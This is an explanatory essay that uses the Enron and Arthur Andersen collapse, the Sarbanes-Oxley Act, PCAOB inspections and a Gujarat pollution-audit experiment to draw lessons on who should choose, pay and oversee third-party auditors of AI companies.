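# Financial auditing after Enron as a model and warning for third-party AI audits

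## Enron, Arthur Andersen and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron was a Houston energy company, the seventh largest public company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that overstated Enron's profits and left out hundreds of millions of dollars of debt. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put the auditors of public companies under a new oversight board. People who design audits of AI companies look to this history because they also want outsiders to check claims that the public cannot check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) takes financial auditing as one of its models and recommends an "auditor of auditors" based on the Sarbanes-Oxley board.

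### What a financial audit is

A company's managers write its accounts, and investors cannot inspect the books behind them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, therefore requires audited accounts when a public company registers new securities and every year after that (Congressional Research Service, 2002). An outside accounting firm tests the company's internal controls (the procedures that prevent and catch errors and fraud in the records), samples transactions rather than rechecking every entry, and looks for outside evidence, such as a bank's confirmation of a loan. It then gives an opinion on the accounts.

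A clean or "unqualified" opinion states that the accounts fairly present the company's position, in all material respects, under generally accepted accounting principles. An error is material if it would matter to someone relying on the accounts. The auditor offers reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence, that no such error remains. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) cites a 1969 appeals court ruling that following the accounting rules is evidence of good faith but not conclusive, because the accounts as a whole must still give a fair picture.

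Auditors sort audits by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself, through its own staff or a contractor working for management. In a second-party audit, someone with a stake in the organisation's business, such as a customer of a supplier, examines it. In a third-party audit, an outside party meant to be independent of the auditee (the organisation under audit) examines it against stated criteria. In finance, the yearly audit of a public company counts as third-party, although the company pays for it. Some researchers on AI audits are stricter and treat any auditor under contract to the auditee as a second party. At Enron the categories overlapped, because the company hired Andersen for internal audit work as well as the outside audit.

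### How Enron hid debt and losses

Under traditional accounting, a company carries an asset at what it paid and records income as it earns it, whereas under mark-to-market accounting it carries the asset at current market value and immediately books each change in value as a profit or loss. Market value is simple to determine for a traded share, but Enron held many assets without a ready market price, such as multi-year contracts to deliver energy, whose value had to be estimated with a model. A company that expects to earn $5 million a year from a twenty-year contract can then book much of the profit when it signs, before it receives any cash. If the estimate proves too high, it will have to book a loss later.

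Companies have a lot of discretion when they estimate the value of energy contracts. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that when Enron's divisions disagreed in May 2000 over how to value these contracts, the company chose the more aggressive model and its board did not object. After the bankruptcy, Enron told the SEC that it would write down $14 billion of assets, whose values might reflect errors or irregularities, and another $10 billion on trading positions and collateral.

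Enron needed cash for projects that would earn little for years. More borrowing would have threatened the credit rating on which its trading business depended, and issuing new shares would have diluted earnings per share. Enron instead placed assets and debts in special-purpose entities, separate legal bodies that a company sets up for a narrow task. It could leave such an entity off its own balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the entity, put in equity worth at least 3% of its assets, and kept that money at risk throughout.

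Chewco did more than any other vehicle to force Enron to restate its accounts. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), prepared for Enron's board, traces its origins to JEDI, an investment partnership to which Enron had contributed $250 million of its own stock and the Californian public pension fund CalPERS $250 million in cash. The two partners shared control, so Enron kept JEDI's debt off its balance sheet. In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to move into a larger partnership and agreed to buy out its stake in JEDI for $383 million. Without a new independent partner, Enron would have had to bring JEDI onto its books.

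Enron helped set up Chewco to be that partner, under Michael Kopper, an employee who reported to the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. No outside investor would put money in. By the end of December the purchase rested on this financing:

- a $240 million loan from Barclays Bank, which Enron guaranteed;
- a $132 million advance from JEDI, the very partnership Chewco was buying into;
- $11.5 million described as equity, almost exactly 3% of the total.

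Kopper supplied about $125,000 of the equity. The other $11.4 million also came from Barclays, which lent it to two shell companies behind Chewco. The paperwork used the terms "certificates" and "yield" instead of "notes" and "interest" so that Barclays could treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity. Barclays then asked for security, and JEDI wired $6.6 million in cash into reserve accounts pledged to the bank. The money covered by this collateral was not at risk, so even if the loans counted as equity, only about $4.9 million was exposed, or 1.3% of the total against the required 3%. Chewco therefore failed the test from the day the deal closed, and so did JEDI, because its treatment depended on Chewco's.

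Enron corrected this only in November 2001. Powers and colleagues give the effect of bringing Chewco and JEDI onto the books, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 711 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 561 |
| 1999 | 893 | 153 | 685 |
| 2000 | 979 | 91 | 628 |

Kopper and a friend, for their $125,000, received more than $10 million when Enron bought Chewco out.

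JEDI also held 12 million Enron shares at market value, and Enron booked part of their rise in value as its own income, which accounting principles generally forbid. According to Andersen's working papers, the gain was $126 million in the first quarter of 2000 alone. When the shares fell a year later, Enron discussed the loss with Andersen and then left its portion, roughly $90 million, out of its accounts.

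Enron used Chewco mainly to hide debt, and four entities it called the Raptors to hide losses. A hedge is a contract under which somebody else bears the loss if an investment falls in value, and Enron claimed to have hedged a large group of its investments with the Raptors. The outside equity came from LJM2, a partnership that Fastow ran, with the board's approval, while he was Enron's chief financial officer. Nearly everything else in the Raptors was Enron's own stock or rights to it. If the investments and Enron's shares fell together, the Raptors could not pay, so Enron in effect still bore the risk. The Raptors nevertheless supplied $532 million of the $650 million in pre-tax earnings that Enron reported for the second half of 2000.

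By March 2001 two of the Raptors could not cover what they owed. Enron supported them with more than $800 million of contracts for its own stock, and so avoided a charge of over $500 million. It stopped supporting them in September, and on 16 October it announced a $544 million after-tax charge and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. Enron was bankrupt within seven weeks of the announcement.

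### Andersen's part

According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Federal prosecutors later put the year's billings at about $58 million. Some of the consulting concerned the deals just described. Powers and colleagues found that Andersen billed $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and Fastow's partnerships, on top of its regular audit fees. Andersen also helped to structure the Raptors and then approved the accounts that contained them.

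Enron called this arrangement an "integrated audit", and its directors thought it was a strength. Robert Jaedicke, a former accounting professor who chaired the board's audit committee, told the Senate that Enron paid Andersen hefty fees so that the accounting judgements on new deals would be right from the beginning. Michael Sutton, a former chief accountant of the SEC, called the integrated audit a "terrible idea". An auditor who sees a structure early can object before any harm is done, but once Andersen had given its advice, a later objection meant finding fault with its own work.

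It is harder to establish how far the fees distorted Andersen's judgement. Powers and colleagues saw only some of the firm's working papers, and Andersen did not let them interview the staff who knew the account. Andersen's chief executive testified that nobody had told the firm about the cash collateral in the Chewco transaction, but the investigators could neither confirm nor disprove his claim.

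Ignorance explains much less of Andersen's conduct in other matters. David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron account, noted in February 1999 that many of the company's practices "push limits", and a colleague confirmed that the audit committee heard this. Jaedicke did not recall the phrase and remembered the auditors expressing comfort. Andersen put Enron in its "maximum" risk category in 1999 and 2000. In February 2001 fourteen senior partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, and the notes of the meeting describe Enron's mark-to-market earnings as "intelligent gambling", but they decided to keep the client. About a week later Duncan told the audit committee that Andersen would issue an unqualified opinion.

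Andersen also had experts to settle difficult accounting questions. It removed one senior partner, Carl Bass, from his oversight role on the Enron account in March 2001 because Enron asked it to. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, which gives the prosecution's side, describes Andersen removing a top accountant whose advice Enron disliked because he was "not sufficiently on board". Andersen's Enron team also let the company add the four Raptors together, so that gains in some concealed losses in others. Andersen's in-house experts considered this a "black and white" violation of accounting principles.

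### The shredding, the trial and the reversal

By the autumn of 2001 Andersen already had reason to fear the SEC. That June it had paid a $7 million fine over its audits of Waste Management, a refuse company, and been ordered not to break the securities laws again. On 9 October one of its lawyers, Nancy Temple, wrote in her notes that an SEC investigation of Enron was "highly probable". The next day a partner urged staff to follow the firm's document policy, under which auditors kept only what supported the final opinion but could not destroy documents once litigation was threatened. He added that if they destroyed material in the normal course and a lawsuit came the day after, "that's great".

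On 23 October, four days after Andersen received a copy of the SEC's letter of inquiry to Enron, Duncan told the whole team to comply with Andersen's document retention policy. Staff shredded paper in bulk and deleted tens of thousands of e-mails and other files. They stopped on 9 November, the day after Andersen received a subpoena.

A grand jury indicted Arthur Andersen in March 2002 for corruptly persuading its employees to withhold documents from an official proceeding. The trial jury declared itself deadlocked after seven days, deliberated for three more and convicted. The sentence was small, a $500,000 fine and five years' probation. But clients had been leaving since the indictment, and SEC rules barred a convicted firm from practising before the agency. Andersen stopped auditing public companies by the end of August 2002.

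Three years later, when little of the firm remained, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) because the trial judge's instructions to the jury were flawed. The statute punished a person who "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuades another, and the justices read this as requiring awareness of doing wrong. The judge had told jurors that they could convict even if Andersen sincerely believed its conduct was lawful. The instructions also let them convict without linking the document destruction to any particular proceeding that Andersen had in mind. The Court did not declare the firm innocent, and the case had never been about the quality of its audits.

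### What the Act changed

The Senate Banking Committee approved its bill in June 2002 by 17 votes to 4. A week later, the telecommunications company WorldCom disclosed an accounting fraud. The full Senate passed the bill 97 to 0 on 15 July (Congressional Record, 2002), and President Bush signed the final law on 30 July.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act responded to the integrated audit by barring an audit firm from selling eight listed kinds of non-audit service to a company it audits, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuation, management functions and internal audit. Other non-audit work, including tax advice, needs prior approval from the audit committee of the company's board. The ban on internal audit covers part of what Andersen did at Enron. The list does not name advice on how to structure a deal, which Andersen sold on the Raptors.

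Two provisions deal with personal closeness between auditor and client. The first requires the lead partner and the reviewing partner to leave an account after five consecutive years. Duncan had led the Enron account since 1997, so a five-year limit would have let him stay through 2001. Congress did not require companies to change audit firms and ordered only a study of the idea. Under the second provision, a cooling-off period, a firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. Enron had hired heavily from Andersen. Its chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, was a former Andersen auditor, but he had moved a decade earlier, so a one-year wait would not have affected him.

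The Act also changed who hires the auditor. Enron's audit committee had a duty to check Andersen's independence but largely took the firm's word. Its chairman, Jaedicke, rarely had contact with Andersen outside official meetings, and the other members Senate staff interviewed never had any. The Act makes the audit committee directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor, and bars its members from taking consulting fees from the company. Lord Wakeham, who sat on Enron's committee, received $72,000 in such fees in 2000. Enron also gave money to institutions that employed two other members, and a ban on fees to directors does not stop such donations.

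Enron's senior executives had said they did not know what their subordinates were doing. Jeffrey Skilling, who was president and then chief executive, said he had been assigned only a minimal role in overseeing Fastow's partnerships. The Act requires the chief executive and finance chief to personally certify each annual and quarterly report, and one who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to twenty years in prison. Managers must also report every year on whether the company's internal controls over financial reporting work, and the auditor must give its own opinion on that assessment. Enron's board had ordered two officers to review every deal with Fastow's partnerships, but Powers and colleagues found that neither had set up a procedure even to identify all the deals.

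In response to the shredding, Congress created a new crime of knowingly destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that has not yet begun. The maximum sentence is twenty years, twice that under the statute used against Andersen. The Department of Justice pointed out that prosecutors need not show that the accused corruptly persuaded anybody. The law did not apply to Andersen because it was passed after the shredding. Congress also required audit firms to keep their working papers for seven years.

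Until 2002, the profession largely enforced these rules itself. Firms reviewed one another. Deloitte & Touche reviewed Andersen in late 2001, with extra attention to the Houston office, but did not examine the Enron work. A former head of Price Waterhouse told senators that the system was "extensive, Byzantine, and insufficient", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002).

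In its place the Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Every firm that audits a US public company must register with the PCAOB, which sets standards for audits, quality control and independence, and can investigate, fine or expel firms. It inspects firms with more than a hundred public clients every year and the others at least once every three years. The PCAOB is a private non-profit corporation under the SEC, which appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. Only two of the five members may be certified public accountants, so the profession cannot hold a majority. The Act originally allowed the SEC to remove members only for cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010.

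A fee on public companies, proportional to their market value, funds the PCAOB. A former member, writing for the Cato Institute, objects that this frees it from the discipline of asking Congress for funds. But it also means that no single company or audit firm can cut off the PCAOB's funding. Congress did not give audit firms similar protection. A company's directors, rather than its managers, now choose its audit firm, but the company still pays the firm.

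## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor is independent when it has no interests or ties that could bias its findings in favour of the organisation it audits. Andersen's independence from Enron was threatened in four ways: it did other business with Enron, depended on the audit fee, grew familiar with the client over the years, and reviewed its own advice.

The accounting profession's ethics code contains a similar list of threats to independence. *Exploring The IESBA Code 5 Independence*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants, lists them as self-interest, self-review, familiarity, advocacy (arguing the client's case) and intimidation. Self-interest covers both fees and side business, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted only side business.

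An arrangement in which the auditee chooses its auditor and pays the fee is called the client-pays model. The case against it has four steps:

1. An auditor that the client chooses and pays has a reason to please the client.
2. That reason changes what auditors report.
3. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act removed only part of it.
4. Somebody other than the client should therefore choose and pay the auditor.

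Even if the first three claims are true, they are not enough to establish the conclusion, because another payer might have its own reasons to want a particular finding, and an auditor who is new to a company knows less about it.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that letting clients choose their auditors changes the findings comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. The regulator certified every audit team and could strike off those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more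 than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected about half and changed four things for them:

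- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditor's readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

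Near the end, the colleges also remeasured emissions at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%.

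Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old. This makes it hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest firms, or to credit the improvement to better firms joining the scheme.

The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the fall at 28%. Most of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties, such as cutting off water or electricity, for plants far above the limit. About a tenth of the plants had been cut off at least once in the year before the study.

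The trial changed assignment, payment and checking together, and its sample was too small to test each part separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If a plant can still pick its auditor, it can shop for a lenient one even if the fee is fixed and comes from a pool. Without checks, a plant and its assigned auditor can agree on a side payment. There are some hints that checking mattered in its own right, though they come from comparisons that were not randomised. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on the checks, and those working under the old rules became more accurate after a recent check.

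Checking the auditor's work is also the hardest part to copy. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney ten days later, but nobody could have checked Enron's valuation of a twenty-year energy contract by taking another measurement. AI audits involve both kinds of work. Another team can rerun a test on an unchanged model, but it has no measurement against which to check a judgement that a company's safeguards are adequate.

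Gujarat adopted the main reforms across the state in 2015. 3ie (2019), the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which helped to fund the research, lists random allocation of auditors, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plant nor the regulator can influence the choice. According to J-PAL, the plants still pay for the audits, but at a fixed price. If most of the harm comes from letting companies choose their auditors and negotiate the fee, reformers elsewhere may not need to find a new source of money for audits.

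### Reputation and long acquaintance

Defenders of the client-pays model reply that an audit is only worth buying if outsiders believe it, so an auditor known for leniency should lose business. Gujarat did have some good auditors under the old rules. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) suggests that these firms survived by using their reputation to shield selected clients from the regulator. Their clients incurred fewer costly penalties, and the firms seemed to earn more from both auditing and consulting, though the estimates are imprecise. A few plants therefore paid for a reputable auditor, but the rest still bought cheap reports.

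Whether reputation works depends on what the client wants from the audit. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of audit systems for people who design AI audits, cites research on car inspections in which owners picked lenient inspectors and tended not to return to stations that had failed them. A driver needs only the certificate, but a company trying to raise money from wary investors has more use for a strict auditor. The survey also cites a study of brokers' share research, which found that analysts publicly recognized for accuracy were more accurate, particularly when they had conflicts of interest. However, the public soon learns whether a share forecast was right, while a bad audit may go unnoticed for years.

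The evidence mostly supports the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's restrictions on auditors selling other services to the companies they audit. Raji and colleagues report that financial auditors did worse work for clients who were willing to buy other services from them later. Car emissions testing stations with more to sell to customers passed more cars that should have failed, and pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives when they also sold them other services. However, one study found no such effect on the expert reports that accounting firms write for takeover targets.

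Long relationships between auditors and clients are harder to judge, because they make auditors friendlier but also teach them about the client. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. Yet other research found that financial audits improve when the team knows the client well. The Act requires the lead partner to leave the audit after five years. One study found few measurable benefits from this rule, although companies corrected more past accounts in the first two years under a new partner. Gujarat's old rules went further and made whole firms rotate, but each new firm also needed the plant's business, and auditors still falsified readings on a large scale.

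Experience may matter more in auditing AI companies than in auditing pollution. Raji and colleagues point out that an auditor could need a long time just to understand the data behind housing advertisements on a large platform. Assigning auditors at random each year would waste much of that knowledge. A longer fixed term, during which the company cannot dismiss the auditor, would keep more of it.

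### What the Act left in place

In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform, including Sarbanes-Oxley, that had fundamentally altered the incentives of third-party auditors. Three former chairmen of the SEC had testified in vain for mandatory auditor rotation. Brundage and colleagues also warn of the "rubber stamping" that they say occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when Sarbanes-Oxley had been in force for several years.

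The Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. This matters because directors are supposed to act for shareholders, who lose money when false accounts are exposed. The same change would help less with AI. If a model assists an attack or gives dangerous medical advice, much of the harm falls on people who own no shares in the developer, so its directors have less reason to hire a strict auditor to protect them.

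Few American audit schemes offer a ready alternative. Raji and colleagues compared thirteen, two of them first-party, one second-party and ten third-party, on five features of their design:

- how the scheme selects its targets and sets the scope of the audit;
- the auditor's independence, including who selects and pays it and whether it must rotate;
- the auditor's privileges, such as access to records and protection from retaliation;
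- professional standards, training and accreditation;
- what happens afterwards, including recommendations and publication.

Their ten third-party schemes divide neatly by who chooses and pays:

| Who chooses and pays | Who audits | What they audit |
|---|---|---|
| The auditee | Private firms | Telecommunications equipment, medical devices, children's products, organic food, financial statements, Californian greenhouse gas reports |
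| The regulator | Public bodies | Aviation whistleblower disclosures, clinical trials, drugs already on sale, nursing homes |

Financial audits belong to the client-pays group, but they have more safeguards than most others in it. They are compulsory and recurring, and auditors must be accredited. They also require auditor rotation, as only the Californian greenhouse gas scheme does. None of the thirteen schemes has a regulator that assigns private auditors, although Gujarat's regulator now does so. American regulators in the sample either let the auditee choose the auditor or send public inspectors.

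Raji and colleagues conclude that auditees should ideally neither select nor directly pay their auditors. They cite the Gujarat trial as showing that auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common pool instead of by the plant. This overstates the evidence, because payment was one of four changes in the trial, and random assignment is at least as plausible an explanation for the improvement.

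### Early audits of AI products

Pymetrics and HireVue, which sell software for screening job applicants, had already commissioned outside audits when Raji and colleagues wrote. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) describes both cases. Pymetrics hired academic researchers, who examined its code, tested the software on deliberately biased data, and published their methods and results in full. But Pymetrics paid for the study, several of its employees were co-authors, and it helped frame the questions under what the auditors called a "cooperative audit". When the company marketed the study as a third-party audit, many researchers signed an open letter objecting.

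HireVue hired ORCAA, a consultancy run by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA reviewed documents on one of HireVue's hiring assessments and interviewed people inside and outside the company, but did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue made readers sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the report, and critics accused the company of misrepresenting the results. Changing who paid for these audits would have solved only part of the problem, because Pymetrics influenced the questions its audit addressed, and HireVue controlled what ORCAA could examine and what the public could read.

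To find out how common such limits were, Costanza-Chock and co-authors identified 438 people at 189 organisations involved in AI auditing. They held ten interviews and received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had worked on an audit. Most respondents were American, so the results are weak evidence about practice elsewhere.

Of the 43 auditors who were asked for a link to their work, only 7 supplied any documentation, and 4 linked to results. Several cited confidentiality agreements with clients. O'Neil told the interviewers that she could not demand disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me". Reputation seemed to depend on publication, since everyone whom more than one respondent named as best in the field had published at least one audit. To win clients, auditors were giving up the publications that would have earned them their peers' respect.

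Auditors also had little power over what happened after an audit. About 65% said the auditee had not committed to fixing problems within a set time, and 80% had recommended changes that the auditee never made. None of the companies' internal auditors reported lacking technical access or data, compared with 58% of contractors and 50% of auditors with no contract. Some companies preferred not to be audited. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit firm Parity, said many legal teams felt safer not knowing how much their models discriminated.

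Costanza-Chock and colleagues make six recommendations:

- require owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clear standards;
- tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them;
- require disclosure of the main findings;
- include real-world harm in audits, with standard ways to report incidents;
- involve the people most likely to suffer harm;
- evaluate auditors formally and consider accrediting them.

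In the survey, 95% of respondents supported compulsory audits and 82% supported compulsory disclosure, though they split over whether to disclose full results or only key measures. Accreditation was unpopular, with 75 respondents ranking it last among their regulatory priorities. Compulsory disclosure would directly address O'Neil's difficulty, since a client could no longer find a rival auditor willing to keep everything secret. The recommendations call for independent auditors but don't specify who should choose or pay them.

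Raji and colleagues go further, proposing that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay it. An oversight board would set rules on rotation, discipline and non-audit services. The researchers also want a national incident reporting system, narrowly defined audit questions and repeat audits after release. Accreditation would be open to journalists and public interest groups as well as academics, and a register of audit reports would be public, at least in summary, or open to vetted readers. They admit that their evidence is selective and mostly American, and that it mixes audits with government inspections. They also admit that they examined each feature separately, although the effects may depend on one another. For example, access may only help if the auditor is also independent.

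### Access as a second form of dependence

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, also control evaluators' access to those models. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that developers took part in evaluations voluntarily, under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public could rarely see, and could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Evaluators who wanted to examine the next model had to stay on good terms with its developer, so they faced implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that might lead to their losing access.

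Philanthropy pays for part of the work, but a non-profit that takes no money from a developer still faces this pressure because it can lose its access. The developer does not need to find a more lenient replacement, whereas a public company that dismisses its financial auditor must hire another. Raji and colleagues found that all the third-party schemes they compared gave auditors some route to confidential information, and considered the lack of such a route the most significant weakness in AI auditing. Paying evaluators from a public fund would achieve little if developers could still deny them access.

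### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues list several replacements for the client-pays model in AI, and single out insurers and regulators as payers whose interests fit better with an accurate assessment. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risks will lose money on claims, so it has good reason to want an accurate audit. That reason doesn't extend to harm above the policy's limit, or harm for which nobody can successfully sue, because the insurer doesn't pay for either.

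A pool run by a regulator would be closest to the Gujarat trial. The regulator would have to set a realistic fee, because many auditors could not afford to do the work at the old market price. Another option is a levy on the whole industry, and in some cases even a small one could pay for a large expansion of AI auditing. A similar charge already funds the board that oversees financial auditors. But if an industry body both collected the levy and picked the auditors, developers would still be choosing their own auditors, jointly instead of individually. Business customers in regulated or high-stakes sectors could also pay, though their interest in whether a product works is more direct than their interest in its dangers to other people. A scheme could also combine several of these sources.

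Brundage and colleagues do not yet endorse any of the alternatives. They consider the evidence on them too limited and the best model for frontier AI unclear, and they call for urgent research. In the meantime, they recommend safeguards that would work under any payment model, including the present one. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor, and staff moving between developers and audit firms would have to observe a cooling-off period.

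## Who oversees the auditors

Rules on fees and cooling-off periods work only if somebody checks that auditors follow them. For financial auditors, the PCAOB has done so since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act ended the profession's self-regulation. It has four powers, and proposals for AI auditors often include some without the others:

- setting standards for what an auditor must do before giving an opinion;
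- accreditation, or deciding who may practise, which the PCAOB does by registering firms;
- inspection, or going back over audits that a firm has already finished;
- discipline, from fines to expulsion.

Accreditation tests whether an auditor is qualified, usually before it starts work. Andersen employed plenty of experts and would have passed easily, but an inspector reading its Enron files could have seen that the firm overruled them.

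### How an inspection works

PCAOB inspectors review a sample of a firm's finished audits, mostly ones they consider risky. They read the working papers, question the audit team and send the firm their criticisms in writing. In 2024 they examined 930 audits at 232 firms, according to the former board member who wrote for the Cato Institute.

After the PCAOB inspects an audit firm, it sends the firm a draft report, which the firm has 30 days to challenge, according to a 2026 post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. The board can change its findings in response. Once it issues the final report, the firm has up to 30 days to ask the SEC for a review. The SEC can decline, and may overturn a finding only if it was arbitrary and capricious. The PCAOB then publishes the report, but the draft and the firm's objections remain confidential by law.

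Part I.A of the inspection report lists the most serious findings, in which the firm gave its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The accounts may still have been correct. Because inspectors look for risky audits, the share with such findings probably overstates how common the problem is across all of a firm's work.

The PCAOB puts its criticisms of a firm's quality control, meaning how the firm trains, supervises and reviews its staff, in a separate part of the inspection report that is not public at first. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, this part never becomes public if the firm fixes the problems to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months. The threat of publication gives firms a reason to act, but investors learn of a weakness only if the firm fails to fix it in time, and sometimes much later. In October 2011 the PCAOB published criticisms of Deloitte's quality control from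 a report dated May 2008. This was the first time it had done so to one of the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers), whose clients make up about 80% of the US stock market by value.

### What inspections have achieved

Some of the best evidence that inspections improve audits comes from outside the United States. Many foreign companies with US listings use auditors in their home countries, and some governments refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016). The auditors it could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in internal controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. The two groups did not differ in these ways before inspections began, so other differences between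 the countries are a less likely explanation.

Oversight also seems to have driven out weak firms. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small firms stopped auditing public companies between 2001 and 2008. The firms that left were of lower quality than those that stayed, and their former clients' new auditors were more likely to warn that the company might not survive. The Act brought new costs as well as inspections, so inspections may not explain all of the exits.

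The number of registered US firms fell again, by about 25%, between 2021 and December 2025, according to Allison Henry's *US Audit Board Needs Structural Reform, Insulation From Politics* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). Henry is with the Pennsylvania Institute of Certified Public Accountants, whose members include the auditors that the PCAOB regulates, and she links the decline to unstable regulation. The decline would be less worrying if the firms that left were again the weak ones, but the total doesn't show whether they were.

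The PCAOB's own results for the Big Four have improved quickly. The CLS Blue Sky Blog gives the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A finding:

| Year of inspection | Big Four audits with a Part I.A finding |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. The blog's author doubts that the audits themselves improved that much. If the earlier trend had continued, the overall rate for 2025 would have been between 14% and 17%. The PCAOB published a staff study to explain the previous year's improvement, but released nothing similar with the 2025 results in August 2026.

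The report dates are also odd. The four reports on the 2024 inspections all carried the same date, but those for 2025 ranged from 21 May 2026 for Deloitte and KPMG to 22 July for Ernst & Young. One possible explanation is that firms persuaded the board to remove findings. Intervention by the SEC is less likely, because the PCAOB normally posts a redacted report during an SEC review, and it posted none.

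The author admits this is speculation. The author also puts the chance that a drop this large is random at 1 in 14,000, but that does not rule out a change in which audits inspectors picked. The firms' clients could help settle the matter, since an audit committee can ask its auditor for the draft findings. Congress could probably demand them too.

The Cato Institute's writer distrusts the figures for the opposite reason, arguing that inspectors inflate deficiency rates by penalising missing paperwork. The writer cites as proof that rates rose while fewer companies had to correct their published accounts. The Big Four's rates have fallen since 2023, so the claim that rates are rising is out of date, at least for them. The decline in corrections could also mean that inspections are making auditors more careful.

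### Leaked lists, a sham auditor and the Big Four

Inspection results mean little if the firm knows which audits the inspectors will choose. From 2015, KPMG obtained confidential lists of its audits due for inspection from former PCAOB employees it had hired and from one person who still worked there. Senior staff used the lists to review and revise the working papers for those audits before the inspectors arrived. The scheme was exposed in 2017 after a KPMG partner reported it. In 2019 the SEC fined the firm $50 million for this and because its auditors had cheated on internal training exams.

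Most revolving-door rules concern auditors who go to work for their clients. The problem at KPMG was that staff moved there from its overseer. An overseer of AI auditors would face the same problem, because it and the audit firms would recruit from the same small group of specialists.

The case of BF Borgers, a Colorado firm with hundreds of small clients, shows that inspection is of limited use without prompt discipline. In May 2024 the SEC found that the firm had failed to follow PCAOB standards in work used in more than 1,500 filings. Staff had copied old working papers, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. PCAOB inspectors had already found serious deficiencies in its audits, but the firm had kept practising. The SEC banned the firm and its owner permanently and fined them $14 million in total. Clients, including Donald Trump's media company, had to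 find new auditors at once.

A regulator could hardly shut down a firm as large as KPMG. Andersen's collapse reduced the number of firms large enough to audit the biggest multinationals from five to four. A firm cannot audit a bank while selling it prohibited consulting services, so a large bank may have only one or two realistic alternatives to its current auditor. If another large firm closed, some companies might have none. Prosecutors faced this problem in 2005, when KPMG admitted to selling illegal tax shelters. They agreed to defer prosecution in return for $456 million and changes at the firm, and KPMG survived.

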